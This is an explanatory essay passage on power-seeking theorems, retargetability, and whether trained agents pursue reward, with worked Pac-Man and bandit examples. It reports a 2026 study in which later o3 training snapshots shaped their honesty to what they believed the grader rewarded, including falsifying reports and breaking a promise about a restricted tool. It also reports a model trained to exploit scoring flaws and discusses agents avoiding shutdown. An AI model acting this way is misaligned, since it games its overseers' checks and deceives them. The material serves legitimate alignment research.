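The theorem is about behaviour, so the objection doesn't affect it. Two policies that choose the same action in every state earn the same reward, even if one is a table and the other a brain. The objection matters when we apply the theorem to a neural network. We can set a table's entry for the fork without changing any other entry. A network uses the same parameters everywhere, so what it does at the fork depends on what it learned in the other 99% of episodes. If most of those episodes rewarded the robot for following instructions, it may walk into shutdown when told to. If they rewarded it for continuing to move, it may avoid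 shutdown even when the reward there is high. Both robots can be nearly optimal, and counting reward functions will not distinguish them.

Ngo also argued that instrumental convergence concerns how an agent pursues its learned goals after training, and that these goals may look very different from reward functions. Perhaps networks easily learn rules of conduct but rarely learn to plan towards outcomes. Agents could then do well in training on almost any reward function without developing the usual instrumental subgoals. Turner conceded that this was an important consideration, but maintained that the theorems helped to predict what a very capable agent would *not* do if it actually pursued its reward.

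### Reward as a training signal

Turner himself later attacked that condition in his essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), which is about an ambiguity that runs through the 2021 paper. In the theorem, the reward function is the goal that the agent's policy maximises, whereas in training it produces the numbers that the training program uses to adjust the policy's parameters. This difference matters a great deal for a learned policy, but hardly at all for an optimal one, which by definition does as well as possible by the reward function in every state.

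In the update rule given earlier, the reward only controls how strongly the program reinforces the actions the agent has just taken. The network does not need to receive the reward as an input, and after training the policy runs without it.

Each update strengthens whatever computation in the network led to the rewarded actions. Turner describes this by saying that reward "chisels" cognition into the agent. But many computations can lead to the same action. If room A has a green door and the robot gets a reward for entering the room, the robot might learn to head for room A, to head for green doors, or to do whatever it predicts will bring reward. The reward doesn't favor any of these over the others as long as they all lead the robot through the same door.

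Training then strengthens different computations depending on what the network was already doing. Turner argued that an agent early in training has no concept of reward, so it will come to care about other things first. Similarly, people come to value their friends long before they hear about the brain's reward system.

Turner concluded that deep reinforcement learning, meaning reinforcement learning with neural networks, will not produce agents that value their reward signal primarily and for its own sake. He defined a *reward optimizer* as an agent that reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. For example, it would choose to get the reward for eating pizza without eating any over eating pizza without the reward. The definition concerns choices, so an agent can meet it without representing reward explicitly. Turner also concluded that a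 reward function is not a utility function, which ranks outcomes by how good they are.

If Turner is right, a robot could act optimally in every state it met during training, and the theorem still wouldn't predict what it does in other states. Training can't enforce the best action in a state that never comes up, and real training may never include a serious attempt to switch the system off. This doesn't make the robot safe, because an agent that wants to pass through green doors also has a reason to stay switched on. But a theorem about such an agent has to be about the goals it has learned, which the training reward function doesn't determine.

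Ngo had reached a similar view before Turner but said that Turner's essay put it far too strongly. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano also criticized the essay, arguing that once a system understands the world well, a policy of choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded will tend to score higher than other policies, so training will tend to select it.

In September 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly from the rewards it receives and don't plan with a model of the environment. This excludes programs such as AlphaZero, which plays board games by searching ahead for moves that lead to valuable positions. The pseudonymous writer Gwern argued that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. This disagreement led to the forum post *when is reward ever the optimization target*, which asks for proofs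 or experiments to settle it.

Gwern's argument applies even to the methods Turner had in mind. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two levers and sees the reward from each pull, but the better lever occasionally becomes the worse one without warning. To score well over many episodes, the network has to learn to treat recent rewards as evidence and pull the lever with the higher expected reward. The training algorithm only reinforces past actions, but it has produced a policy that works out how to maximise reward. Evolution similarly produced people who plan, though it can't plan itself.

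Turner's main point still holds. We can't infer that an agent pursues reward just because it was trained with reward. Christiano and Gwern describe a way training could still produce an agent that does, but experiments are needed to find out whether this happens in practice.

### Turner's verdicts on his own theorems

Turner was at first confident that the 2021 results would generalise to learned policies, but he later lost that confidence. On 28 January 2023, he and his colleagues revised the preprint, adding a note that optimal and learned policies can differ in kind. Around the same time, Turner wrote that the paper "super strongly" made the mistake of treating reward as the agent's target, and that optimal policies were a red herring for alignment. He was still proud of the paper, which he thought was well written within its scope.

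Turner's judgement soon became harsher. In May 2023 he added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, the blog post that first presented the theorems. He called it "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment" and said he expected it to harm readers' intuitions unless they had absorbed his essay on reward. In a similar note on its sequel, *Seeking Power is Convergently Instrumental in a Broad Class of Environments*, he objected that reward functions are not goals and that real policies are not optimal. In both notes he refers readers to his later theorems, which replace optimality with retargetability. These are Turner's own verdicts, and the 2021 paper has four other authors.

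By September 2024 Turner was no longer very pessimistic about technical alignment, and most of the risk he still saw came from people misusing AI. But in a later essay looking back at language models up to 2025, he moved somewhat closer to his critics' view of reward. He had argued that agents develop other values before they have the concept of reward. He withdrew that argument because language models are trained on text about reward, and about AI systems that pursue it, before reinforcement learning begins. He now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, partly because a model might learn the stereotype that clever AIs always want reward and then act it out.

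He still predicts that ordinary training will not produce a reward optimizer. He says he would be proved wrong if a model chose reward over completing the task more than 70% of the time across varied tasks, without anyone having trained or told it to maximise reward. The model would also have to interfere with the reward signal itself, for example by tampering with the reward function or deceiving whatever assigns the reward. Writing a test's expected answers into a program doesn't count, since that is only an unintended way of completing the task.

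His argument does not support a conclusion as strong as "practically irrelevant." If some trained policies pursue their reward, even in part, theorems about agents that pursue reward are relevant to them. How relevant depends on how common such policies are and whether further training makes them more common.

### Does stronger training close the gap?

Defenders of the theorems usually argue that learned policies will get closer to optimal as training improves. Better training does reduce the shortfall in score, but the shortfall has to become smaller than the reward lost by taking the worse branch at the fork, and that loss may be tiny. An agent that explores better also finds more of its options. It is much less clear that more training makes a policy aim at its reward, because two policies with different aims can earn identical scores, and selecting for higher scores then favours neither.

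The question is difficult to study for the same reason. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) starts from the problem that a model pursuing the judgement of its grader (the program or model that scores answers) behaves just like one pursuing the intended objective whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To separate the two, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues changed what a model believed about its grader and observed whether its behaviour followed (*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, 2026).

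They did this by fine-tuning the model on invented articles, textbooks and papers written as though some fact were true, because models can discount claims in a prompt. In one set of documents, the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to write a loop in Python, while the developer's leadership prefers ordinary for-loops. They fine-tuned a second copy of the model on documents with these preferences swapped.

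The conflict between the two authorities is essential. A model that only learned that its grader likes comprehensions might start writing them because it assumed that users like them too, or because the documents had brought them to mind. The measure is the difference between the two copies:

$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f).$$

Here $f$ is a feature such as comprehensions, $\neg f$ is its opposite, and each rate is how often a copy's answers show $f$ rather than $\neg f$. The letters in brackets show which feature the grader $G$ and the opposing authority $D$ each prefer in the documents. If the first copy used comprehensions in 80% of its answers and the second in 30%, the gap would be 50 points. A model that ignored both authorities would score about zero, and one that always obeyed the grader would score 100.

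Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models whose dispositions they had reason to know. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to exploit flaws in how tasks are scored. Its grader gap on comprehensions averaged 86 points, against 33 for the unmodified model. The gap changed far less in a second model that had learned such exploits less thoroughly. The researchers also trained three models to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership, and on short Python tasks each model favoured the one it had been trained to please.

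They then applied the method to snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run for capabilities, which included no safety training. The grader gap on three coding-style features tended to grow from the early snapshots to the late ones. The gap stayed small and changed less when the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and leadership, so o3 had not simply become more obedient to everyone.

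The same held for more serious choices. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds it can't finish the task without that tool. In another, it faces negative consequences unless it falsifies regulatory reports. The late snapshot's honesty depended heavily on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or completing the task at all costs, while the early snapshot's behaviour depended on this only a little.

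This is good evidence that how closely a policy pursues its reward can change during training. When the documents changed the models' beliefs about the grader, their behaviour changed too, so the late snapshots were not just repeating habits that had once earned reward. Reinforcement learning made o3 more sensitive to what it thought would score well, roughly as one would expect from Christiano's argument. But this was one training run, and the results don't show how the finished o3 behaves after safety training.

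These tests also don't refute Turner's narrower claim, which is only that agents would not come to value reward primarily and for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it values the grader's approval for its own sake or uses it to protect some other aim, such as avoiding modification. The tests also didn't require the model to choose between reward and a completed task, or to tamper with the reward signal, so they don't meet the conditions Turner set for changing his mind.

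Agents that seek reward in this sense also differ from the agents in the theorem about shutdown, which maximise their average reward over an endless run. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) describes the classic reward-seeker as a system that wants high reward on the current episode, and argues that several similar motivations are at least comparably plausible and carry different risks. An agent that cares only about the current episode has a reason to resist being switched off halfway through a task, but not once the grader has scored its work.

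## How does retargetability replace optimality?

Nobody can reliably predict what goals, if any, a training run will give an AI system, so a theorem that doesn't require such a prediction would be useful. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) proved one in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. It replaces optimality with *retargetability*, which roughly means that rearranging an input to an agent's decision procedure can switch its choice from one set of outcomes to another.

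The running example simplifies the Pac-Man scene to three possible endings. Pac-Man can go left, where the ghost catches him at once, or go right and finish with either an apple or a cherry. Let $A$ be the set containing only the ghost outcome, and $B$ the set containing the apple and cherry outcomes. Pac-Man must stay alive to reach anything in $B$.

### Redirecting a choice

A decision procedure takes a parameter $\theta$ and picks an outcome, perhaps with some randomness. The probability that it picks an outcome in the set $X$ is $f(X \mid \theta)$. In Pac-Man, the parameter can be a utility function that assigns a number to each way the game can end, but it doesn't have to be a goal. In one of Turner and Tadepalli's examples, it is a whole number from 1 to 6, and Pac-Man dies if the number is 1 and survives otherwise.

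Parameters have orbits under permutation, just as reward functions do. A procedure is *simply retargetable* from $A$ to $B$ if one permutation $\phi$ redirects every parameter that favours $A$:

$$f(A \mid \theta) > f(B \mid \theta) \;\Longrightarrow\; f(B \mid \phi\theta) > f(A \mid \phi\theta).$$

Swapping 1 and 2 is enough for the dial. By Proposition 3.4, if a procedure is simply retargetable from $A$ to $B$, then in every orbit at least as many members favour $B$ as favour $A$. This is the orbit-level tendency of the 2021 paper, stated without reference to optimal policies.

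Often several permutations will do the job, and counting them gives a stronger result. A procedure is *n-fold retargetable* from $A$ to $B$ if, for each orbit, there are $n$ permutations that meet these conditions:

- Applied to any member of the orbit that favours $A$, each permutation produces a parameter that favours $B$.
- That new parameter is among the ones under consideration.
- Two different permutations never produce the same parameter, even if they start from different members that favour $A$.

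Under Theorem 3.6, every orbit of such a procedure then satisfies

$$\big|\{\theta' : f(B \mid \theta') > f(A \mid \theta')\}\big| \;\geq\; n\,\big|\{\theta' : f(A \mid \theta') > f(B \mid \theta')\}\big|,$$

where $\theta'$ runs over the members of the orbit.

The proof is a counting argument. Suppose ten members of an orbit favour $A$ and $n = 3$. Applying the first permutation to these ten gives ten different parameters that all favour $B$, because a permutation never turns two different parameters into the same one. The other two permutations give ten more each, and the last condition rules out overlap between the three sets. At least thirty members therefore favour $B$. The dial is five-fold retargetable because one can swap 1 with any of the other five numbers, and five settings favour survival while one favours death.

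$B$ is therefore at least as likely as $A$ for at least $n/(n+1)$ of every orbit. The $n$-fold version also settles a conjecture from the 2021 paper. If going right offers 500 copies of the options on the left, going right is better for at least 500 times as many reward functions as going left.

The proof of Theorem 3.6 is short because the definition of retargetability already contains most of the conclusion. In 2021, Turner and colleagues had to prove that swapping rewards redirects an optimal agent. Theorem 3.6 instead assumes that permutations redirect the agent, so anyone applying it to a particular agent has to check this assumption.

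One also can't chain these tendencies together. Imagine a dial with three settings and three possible outcomes, X, Y and Z, with these probabilities:

| Setting | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/6 | 3/6 | 2/6 |
| 2 | 2/6 | 1/6 | 3/6 |
| 3 | 3/6 | 2/6 | 1/6 |

Outcome X is more likely than Y at two of the three parameter settings, Y is more likely than Z at two, and Z is more likely than X at two. So "most parameters favour this outcome" always compares one outcome with another, and these comparisons may not produce an overall ranking.

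### Six ways to assign the same utilities

Suppose the three endings have utilities 10, 5 and 0 in some order. The six possible assignments form one orbit. Turner and Tadepalli compare four kinds of agent on this orbit. The maximiser picks the ending with the highest utility, and the minimiser picks the one with the lowest. The Boltzmann agent, a standard model of noisy choice, picks each ending with probability proportional to $e^{u/T}$, where $u$ is the ending's utility and the "temperature" $T$, here 1, sets how random its choices are. The satisficer picks at random among the endings that are good enough, here those with a utility of at least 3.

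The last four columns give each agent's probability of survival.

| Ghost | Apple | Cherry | Maximiser | Minimiser | Boltzmann | Satisficer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.007 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.007 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.993 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.993 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 1 |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 1 |

The maximiser dies in the top two rows and survives in the other four. Swapping the utilities of the ghost and the apple in the top two rows gives two of the lower four, and swapping the ghost and the cherry gives the other two. The maximiser is therefore two-fold retargetable. The minimiser also survives in four rows and dies in two, though in different rows, because minimising a utility function is the same as maximising its negative. At this temperature, the Boltzmann agent behaves almost exactly like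 the maximiser.

With the satisficer, by contrast, Pac-Man is as likely to die as to survive in the top four rows, because the ghost and one piece of fruit are both good enough. Survival is strictly more likely only in the last two rows. In the caption to their version of these results, Turner and Tadepalli write that two thirds of the permutations strictly favour survival for each of the four agents. That is right for the maximiser, the minimiser and the Boltzmann agent, but the satisficer strictly favours survival in only one third and ties in the rest. The theorem still holds, because it requires only that at least twice as many rows strictly favour survival as strictly favour death, and here the counts are two and zero.

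The satisficer's result also depends on its threshold. If only a utility above 5 is good enough, the satisficer becomes a maximiser and survives in four of the six rows. If every utility is good enough, it picks at random among all three endings, so survival is more likely in all six rows.

### Choices that depend only on expected utility

Turner and Tadepalli's Proposition A.11 extends these results to larger problems and to more kinds of agent. It covers seven procedures in all:

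| Procedure | What it does |
|---|---|
| Rational choice | Counts a set as chosen if it contains an option with the highest expected utility |
| Random tie-breaking | Picks at random among the options that tie for the highest expected utility |
| Anti-rational choice | Counts a set as chosen if it contains an option with the lowest expected utility |
| Boltzmann choice | Favours options with higher expected utility, but with some noise |
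| Best-of-*k* | Draws *k* options at random and takes the best of them |
| Satisficing | Picks at random among the options that reach a threshold |
| Quantilising | Picks at random from the top fraction *q* of the options |

Quantilisers are a proposal by the AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor for agents that optimise less hard than a maximiser.

An option in this setting can be a lottery, such as a 70% chance of the apple and a 30% chance of the cherry. The main condition is that $B$ contains $n$ copies of $A$. This means there are $n$ ways of swapping outcomes that each turn every option in $A$ into an option in $B$ and leave the other copies alone. Each swap must also leave the full menu of options unchanged.

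Under Theorem A.13, the tendency holds for *any* agent whose choice probabilities depend only on the expected utilities of the available options, not just for the seven procedures, given the same condition on copies. This includes an agent that always picks the ending with a utility closest to 5, which would meet the ghost in the two middle rows of the table and survive in the other four. It also includes an agent that flips a coin to decide whether to satisfice or follow the Boltzmann rule.

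The proof uses two properties. These agents ignore labels, so if one swaps two outcomes and also swaps their utilities, the choice probabilities swap along with them. And adding options to a set can't make the agent less likely to pick something from that set. Now suppose that a utility function $u$ favours $A$, and let $\phi$ be a swap that turns $A$ into part of $B$. Then

$$f(B \mid \phi u) \;\geq\; f(A \mid u) \;>\; f(B \mid u) \;\geq\; f(A \mid \phi u),$$

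and so $\phi u$ favours $B$. The first step holds because $B$ contains a copy of $A$, and under $\phi u$ the agent picks that copy exactly as often as it picked $A$ under $u$. The last step is the same argument run in the other direction.

This is the chain of inequalities from the 2021 proof, with the probability of picking from a set in place of the value of the best path. The earlier proof relied only on the agent treating matching options alike, which optimal agents do, and not on it finding the best path. With several copies, a similar argument shows that swaps into different copies never lead to the same utility function, as Theorem 3.6 requires.

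It isn't enough for $B$ to have more options than $A$. Suppose the floor on the right is slippery, so Pac-Man gets the fruit he heads for, apple or cherry, only 70% of the time and the other fruit otherwise. There are still two options on the right and one on the left. But going left always ends with the ghost catching him, while both options on the right have uncertain outcomes, so no swap of outcomes can turn the ghost option into one of them.

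With utilities 10, 9 and 0, a maximiser now prefers death in four of the six permutations. If the ghost is worth 10, the better gamble is worth only 6.3, and if the ghost is worth 9, the better gamble is worth 7. Pac-Man chooses to live only when the ghost is worth 0. With utilities 10, 5 and 0, he would still choose to live in four of the six permutations, but the theorem's conclusion must hold in every orbit, and it fails for 10, 9 and 0. So the new theorem no longer assumes optimality, but it still needs the symmetries of the old one.

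### Random and stubborn agents

An agent that picks one of the three endings at random, whatever its parameter, survives with probability 2/3, so no parameter makes it favour death. The definition of retargetability only restricts parameters that favour $A$, which here is death, so this agent meets it trivially. Turner and Tadepalli contrast it with a "stubborn" agent that always goes to the ghost. That agent isn't retargetable, because every parameter makes it favour death and no permutation changes that.

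Yet both agents ignore their parameter, so nobody could retarget either of them in the everyday sense. An agent that always takes the apple would qualify too, even though its choice is as fixed as that of the agent that always takes the ghost. The formal property therefore guarantees only that the agent isn't fixed on $A$. An agent can have this property either because people can steer it or because it would never pick $A$ anyway.

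### What counting outcomes gains and costs

In the six-row table, the average probability of survival is exactly 2/3 in every column, and the random agent has the same average. This must be true of any agent that ignores labels. Over the whole orbit, the ghost receives each utility as often as the apple and the cherry do, so such an agent chooses the ghost a third of the time on average. The average probability of survival therefore equals the share of endings that require survival, however well or badly the agent chooses.

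The orbit count is more sensitive to how the agent chooses. If we raise the Boltzmann agent's temperature from 1 to 20, it picks the ghost only 42% of the time even when the ghost has the highest utility. Survival is then more likely than death in all six rows, up from four. The higher temperature strengthens the tendency in the formal sense because it makes the agent's choices closer to random draws from the options, most of which are fruit.

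Because the result depends on the number of outcomes, it allows for mistakes, so long as they don't favour particular outcomes. It can also allow for ignorance. In the earlier example with two junctions, the theorem correctly implies that the partly informed agent tends to go left, if we apply it only to the three final states the agent knows how to reach.

The biggest gain is that the trained policy doesn't have to pursue reward, or even represent it. The parameter can be the reward function used in training, and retargetability requires only that rearranging the rewards changes what the trained policy ends up doing. Turner and Tadepalli say in a footnote that they use "reward function" loosely when they treat it as a description of a trained agent's goals, and they cite Turner's essay on the subject. They separately consider whether real training algorithms are retargetable, using the video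 game Montezuma's Revenge.

Theorem 3.6 doesn't require the environment to be fully observed or finite, though Turner and Tadepalli don't yet see how to apply it in cases such as partially observed environments with infinitely many states. Some later critics overlook how little it assumes. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, objects that the theorems from reinforcement learning, including this one, concern agents that maximise a discounted sum of rewards or that were trained to do so. This describes the 2021 theorem well, but in Theorem A.13 the utilities can attach to anything, such as a whole history or the receipt of a physical object. Similarly, Thorstad groups the 2022 theorem with results that build on the 2021 model. The 2022 theorem does keep the orbits, so his doubts about what a rearranged goal can reveal about an actual agent still apply, but it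 doesn't need the Markov decision process.

The main drawback is that the theorem no longer explains why an agent would seek power. Omohundro and Bostrom argue that an agent tries to survive because survival helps it achieve its goal, but the random agent has no goal. It usually survives because most of the available endings require survival. A result that applies equally to this agent can't show that more capable agents will seek power more, or that they will do so for a reason.

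Tarsney, by contrast, assumes that agents maximise expected utility in a finite decision tree, and he models ignorance about their goals with a random utility function whose permutations are all equally likely. He describes expected utility maximisation as an assumption about instrumental rationality that leaves the content of the agent's goals open. His results therefore concern what a rational agent has reason to do and don't cover erratic agents. He finds some truth in the claim that power is a convergent instrumental goal, but he also finds that one often can't rank an agent's options by power without information about its goals. The 2022 theorem is similarly limited, since it doesn't apply when neither set of options contains a copy of the other.

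Another drawback is that the answer depends on what counts as one outcome. Suppose the game has three different "game over" screens, and Pac-Man can choose which one he sees by letting the ghost catch him in different places. Three of the five possible outcomes are now deaths. If each outcome has a different utility, a maximiser dies in three fifths of the permutations of those utilities. Yet the ghost hasn't changed, and a player who cares only about fruit would behave as before.

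The theorem also isn't specific to survival. If $A$ contains only the apple, and $B$ contains the ghost and the cherry, the same argument shows that a maximiser tends not to end up with the apple. Survival stands out only because we chose to group the apple and the cherry together, since Pac-Man must stay alive to reach either. The "power" in the paper's title is therefore an interpretation of $B$, and Theorem 3.6 involves no measure of power. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) makes a related complaint, placing this theorem among those that support the claim that agents keep their options open and avoid shutdown, but not the claim that they pursue power. The complaint is fair, although avoiding shutdown is worrying enough by itself if people are relying on the off switch.

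### When some outcomes start with an advantage

Best-of-*k* and quantilising both draw options at random, and Proposition A.11 assumes that every option is equally likely to be drawn. Most real systems don't sample uniformly. For instance, when a language model writes several answers and keeps the one with the best score, it draws the answers from its learned distribution.

An uneven distribution can reverse the result. Suppose each draw gives the ghost 90% of the time, and the apple and the cherry 5% each. An agent that draws two candidates and keeps the better one will meet the ghost at least 81% of the time, because both draws are the ghost that often. Death is then more likely than survival in all six permutations. A quantiliser that picks from the top half of the same distribution dies at least 80% of the time, because the apple and the cherry together make up at most a fifth of that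 half.

These agents no longer ignore labels. The ghost keeps its advantage however we rearrange the utilities, so Theorem A.13 doesn't apply. Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that their result for quantilisers still holds if the distribution makes every outcome in $B$ at least as likely as every outcome in $A$. The example violates that condition, and a cautious designer might violate it on purpose by having a quantiliser sample from behaviour that people already consider safe.

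When the draw is uneven, competence matters for an agent with a strong initial bias, because it takes enough selection to overcome that bias. With six draws or fewer, the best-of-*k* agent favours death in every permutation. From seven draws on, it favours survival when the ghost has the lowest utility, because the chance that every draw is the ghost is then below one half. From fourteen draws on, it usually finds the best ending even if that ending comes up in only 5% of draws, so it favours survival in four of the six permutations, as a maximiser does.

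### Actions are not outcomes

So far the agent has chosen among final outcomes. One can also apply the theorem to the agent's choice of next action, and the result may be the opposite.

Turner and Tadepalli imagine an agent that can move up, down, left or right, or jump, and that will die unless its first move is down. Suppose the parameter assigns a reward to each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest reward. Five different rewards can be assigned to the actions in 120 ways, and down has the highest reward in only 24 of them. The agent is four-fold retargetable from "down" to the other actions, so under most assignments it chooses one of the others and dies.

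Suppose instead that the parameter assigns utilities to the ways the game can end, and that there are nine endings for a player who survives and one for a player who dies at once. If the ten utilities are all different, a maximiser will go down, and so survive, in nine tenths of their permutations. An agent that chooses among endings therefore tends to live, although by the same theorem an agent that chooses among moves on the same deadly platform tends to die. Any conclusion about survival depends on what the parameter assigns numbers to. Turner's remark on AXRP about goals that depend on the whole history of actions was a similar warning.

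The random agent selects a final outcome at random and then follows a policy that reaches it. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to driving to a randomly chosen destination, as opposed to turning the steering wheel at random. If staying alive takes the right one of five buttons three times in a row, an agent that presses buttons at random survives once in 125 attempts. An agent that picks one of the ten endings at random and knows how to get there survives nine times out of ten. When the theorem is about final outcomes, it therefore assumes that the agent can reach the outcome it picks, though not that it has any skill at choosing one.

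Turner and Tadepalli list retargetability over actions among the cases in which their results are less worrying, and they add that it is also less useful in practice. If an agent responds only to rewards for its next action, someone has to already know how to reach the goal and reward each step. People most want to build systems that can be given a goal and work out the steps themselves.

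## Is gradient-based training retargetable?

Developers set a trained AI system's goal only indirectly, by choosing a reward function and running a training process that produces a policy. To apply their theorem to trained systems, Turner and Tadepalli treat the training process as the decision procedure, with the reward function as its parameter and the trained policy's behavior as its outcome. Retargetability is then a property of the training process, while power-seeking is a property of the policy it produces.

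Training involves chance, because the network's starting parameters are usually random and the policy samples its actions. The same reward function can therefore produce many different policies. Let $f(X \mid R)$ be the probability that a policy trained on the reward function $R$ ends up in the set of outcomes $X$, averaged over all those policies.

Repeated runs of the same training setup can produce very different models. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained a small language model 60 times on the same prompts in the same order, and let it grade its own answers. Some runs produced a model that claimed to have feelings, while others produced one that spoke like a Party loyalist or wrote incoherent strings of hyphenated words. Self-grading probably increases this variation, because a chance preference early in a run can change how the model grades later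 answers, whereas a fixed grader's standards stay the same.

### A learner with five actions

Turner and Tadepalli prove that one simple learning algorithm is retargetable. It is a *bandit* algorithm, which tries one action, receives the reward and starts again. Here the actions are the five moves on the deadly platform described earlier. On each trial the algorithm picks a random action with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise repeats the action with the highest estimated reward so far. After $T$ trials it settles on the action with the highest estimate.

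With many trials, this learner almost certainly finds the best action, as a maximiser would. Turner and Tadepalli prove that, like a maximiser, it is four-fold retargetable from "down" to the other four actions.

Purely random trials ($\varepsilon = 1$) show why the learner doesn't have to be good. Suppose the five rewards are different and positive, and the learner keeps the best action it has tried. If "down" has the highest reward, the learner ends up with it unless none of the $T$ trials was "down", which has probability $(4/5)^T$. After three trials that probability is 0.51, so the learner ends up with another action more often than not, and none of the 120 ways to assign the rewards favours "down". From four trials on, the 24 assignments in which "down" is best favour it and the other 96 don't, a ratio of exactly four to one.

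### Leaving the first room

The bandit learner can reach every outcome in one step. Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player collects treasure in a temple full of traps, is much harder. Turner and Tadepalli ask whether an agent will leave the first room, and their argument about this game is only partly formal.

The argument starts with a maximiser. A reward function assigns a number to every screen the player could see after 1,000 steps, and the maximiser steers towards the one with the highest number. Far more screens are possible outside the first room than inside it, because the player can be in other places, with other items and other scores. If there are $n$ times as many, the maximiser is at least $\lfloor n \rfloor$-fold retargetable from staying in the first room to leaving it.

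Nobody can compute such a policy by exhaustive search, so the paper turns to reinforcement learning with a simpler reward. The agent now gets a fixed number of points for each key, sword, torch and amulet it holds at the end, and the parameter is the list of four point values. DQN, a deep reinforcement learning algorithm from 2015, explores too poorly to leave the first room. Rewards outside the room can't affect what it learns, because it never receives them. Rearranging the four point values doesn't make it leave, so, like the agent that always goes to the ghost, it doesn't meet the definition of retargetability.

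Turner and Tadepalli next imagine an algorithm that can explore three more rooms. The first room contains a key, and the new rooms contain a sword. If the trained policy stays in the first room, the key must be worth more than the sword, and swapping the two values makes the agent leave to get the sword. The example favors leaving even more strongly than this swap suggests, because the agent can also finish with both items. Both have positive value, so an agent that has learned to collect both will leave the first room regardless of which is worth more.

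Turner and Tadepalli require the reward values to be positive and all different because they expect that, under a constant reward, the network's built-in biases would keep it in the first room of Montezuma's Revenge. Go-Explore, a 2021 algorithm that returns to promising places it has already found and explores from there, can probably discover most of the level, and they expect it to be even more retargetable.

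Turner and Tadepalli speculate from this contrast that better algorithms are generally more retargetable. Researchers want algorithms that can train an agent for many different tasks, and such an algorithm must produce different outcomes when the reward changes. Turner and Tadepalli also suggest that reinforcement learning agents in 2022 posed little danger only because they couldn't learn the complicated sequences of actions needed to stay switched on against their designers' wishes.

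This is plausible when the obstacle is reaching an outcome at all, but less so when the skill is in choosing among outcomes already within reach. For example, the random bandit learner tends away from "down" most strongly after three or fewer trials, when it has the least information.

### Procedures that converge

Turner and Tadepalli also conjecture that, under mild conditions, a training procedure that converges to a procedure with an orbit-level tendency will show the same tendency after some finite time. Their example is value iteration, which repeatedly corrects a table of estimated values until the table yields an optimal policy. The table's initial entries stop mattering in the limit, so value iteration that runs long enough should tend towards the same choices as an optimal agent.

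This is easy to prove for a single orbit without ties. The orbit has finitely many members, and each strictly favours one set of outcomes in the limit, so each favours that set from some finite time on. After the latest of these times, this holds for all members at once.

The mild conditions have to deal with ties. The satisficer that accepted any ending worth at least 3 strictly favoured survival in two of its six rows and tied in the rest. A procedure could approach this satisficer while always slightly favouring death by the ghost in the tied rows. At every finite time, four rows would favour death and two survival, even though the limit favours survival in two rows and death in none. There may also be no single time after which the tendency holds for all orbits, because two rewards can be so close together that telling them apart takes arbitrarily long.

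The conjecture helps less with neural networks. The usual guarantee for them is that training converges to a stationary point, and which one it reaches can depend on the starting parameters. When it does, the effect of those parameters persists however long training runs, and the limit itself may not have the tendency.

### A symmetry condition

No one can write down $f(X \mid R)$ for a large network, but one can work out what would have to be true of it. Let $A$ be a small set of outcomes, such as shutdown, and $B$ a larger set. Let $\phi$ be a swap of outcomes that turns $A$ into part of $B$. Training treats the outcomes symmetrically if swapping them in the reward function swaps them in the learned behaviour too:

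$$f(\phi X \mid \phi R) = f(X \mid R).$$

The proof needs only one half of this, for the small set:

$$f(\phi A \mid \phi R) \;\geq\; f(A \mid R) \quad \text{for every } R.$$

In words, however likely training is to produce shutdown under some reward function, it must be at least as likely to produce shutdown's partner once the two have exchanged rewards. Now suppose that $R$ favours $A$. Then

$$f(B \mid \phi R) \;\geq\; f(\phi A \mid \phi R) \;\geq\; f(A \mid R) \;>\; f(B \mid R) \;\geq\; f(\phi A \mid R) \;\geq\; f(A \mid \phi R).$$

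The first and fourth steps hold because $\phi A$ is part of $B$. The second step is the condition, and the last applies the condition to $\phi R$, since swapping twice restores $R$. So $\phi R$ favours $B$. Training is therefore simply retargetable from $A$ to $B$, and in every orbit at least as many members favour $B$ as favour $A$.

This argument doesn't require the policy to be optimal or to have reward as its goal. It still holds if the training process is biased towards the larger set, but it can fail if the bias is towards the smaller set.

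The corridor robot has such a bias even if its policy is a plain table and it starts by choosing at random. At first, it tries shutdown in half of its attempts and each of the three rooms in only a sixth, because the rooms lie behind a second choice. With a reward of 1 for shutdown and 0.5 for room A, the first updates push it towards shutdown. Swapping these two rewards while room B keeps its 0.2 does not redirect the robot, because the first updates still push it towards shutdown, as in the earlier calculation.

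The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the tendency can persist in a weaker form when the condition fails. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the first updates at the fork favour the hall, on average, for 75 of the orbit's 120 reward functions and shutdown for 45. An optimal robot would choose the hall for 90 and shutdown for 30.

### What breaks the symmetry

Random starting parameters make individual runs differ, but this matters less than one might expect because $f$ averages over runs. If a network receives each state as an arbitrary label, and its starting parameters come from the same distribution for every label, no outcome has an advantage on average.

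A fixed starting preference can make a learner favour the same action however the rewards are assigned. Suppose the bandit learner always tries "down" first, explores on one trial in ten and gets only five trials. If all rewards are positive and its estimates start at zero, it has a 72% chance of never trying anything else, in which case it favours "down" in all 120 assignments. More trials would eventually remove this preference, but only because there are just five actions to try.

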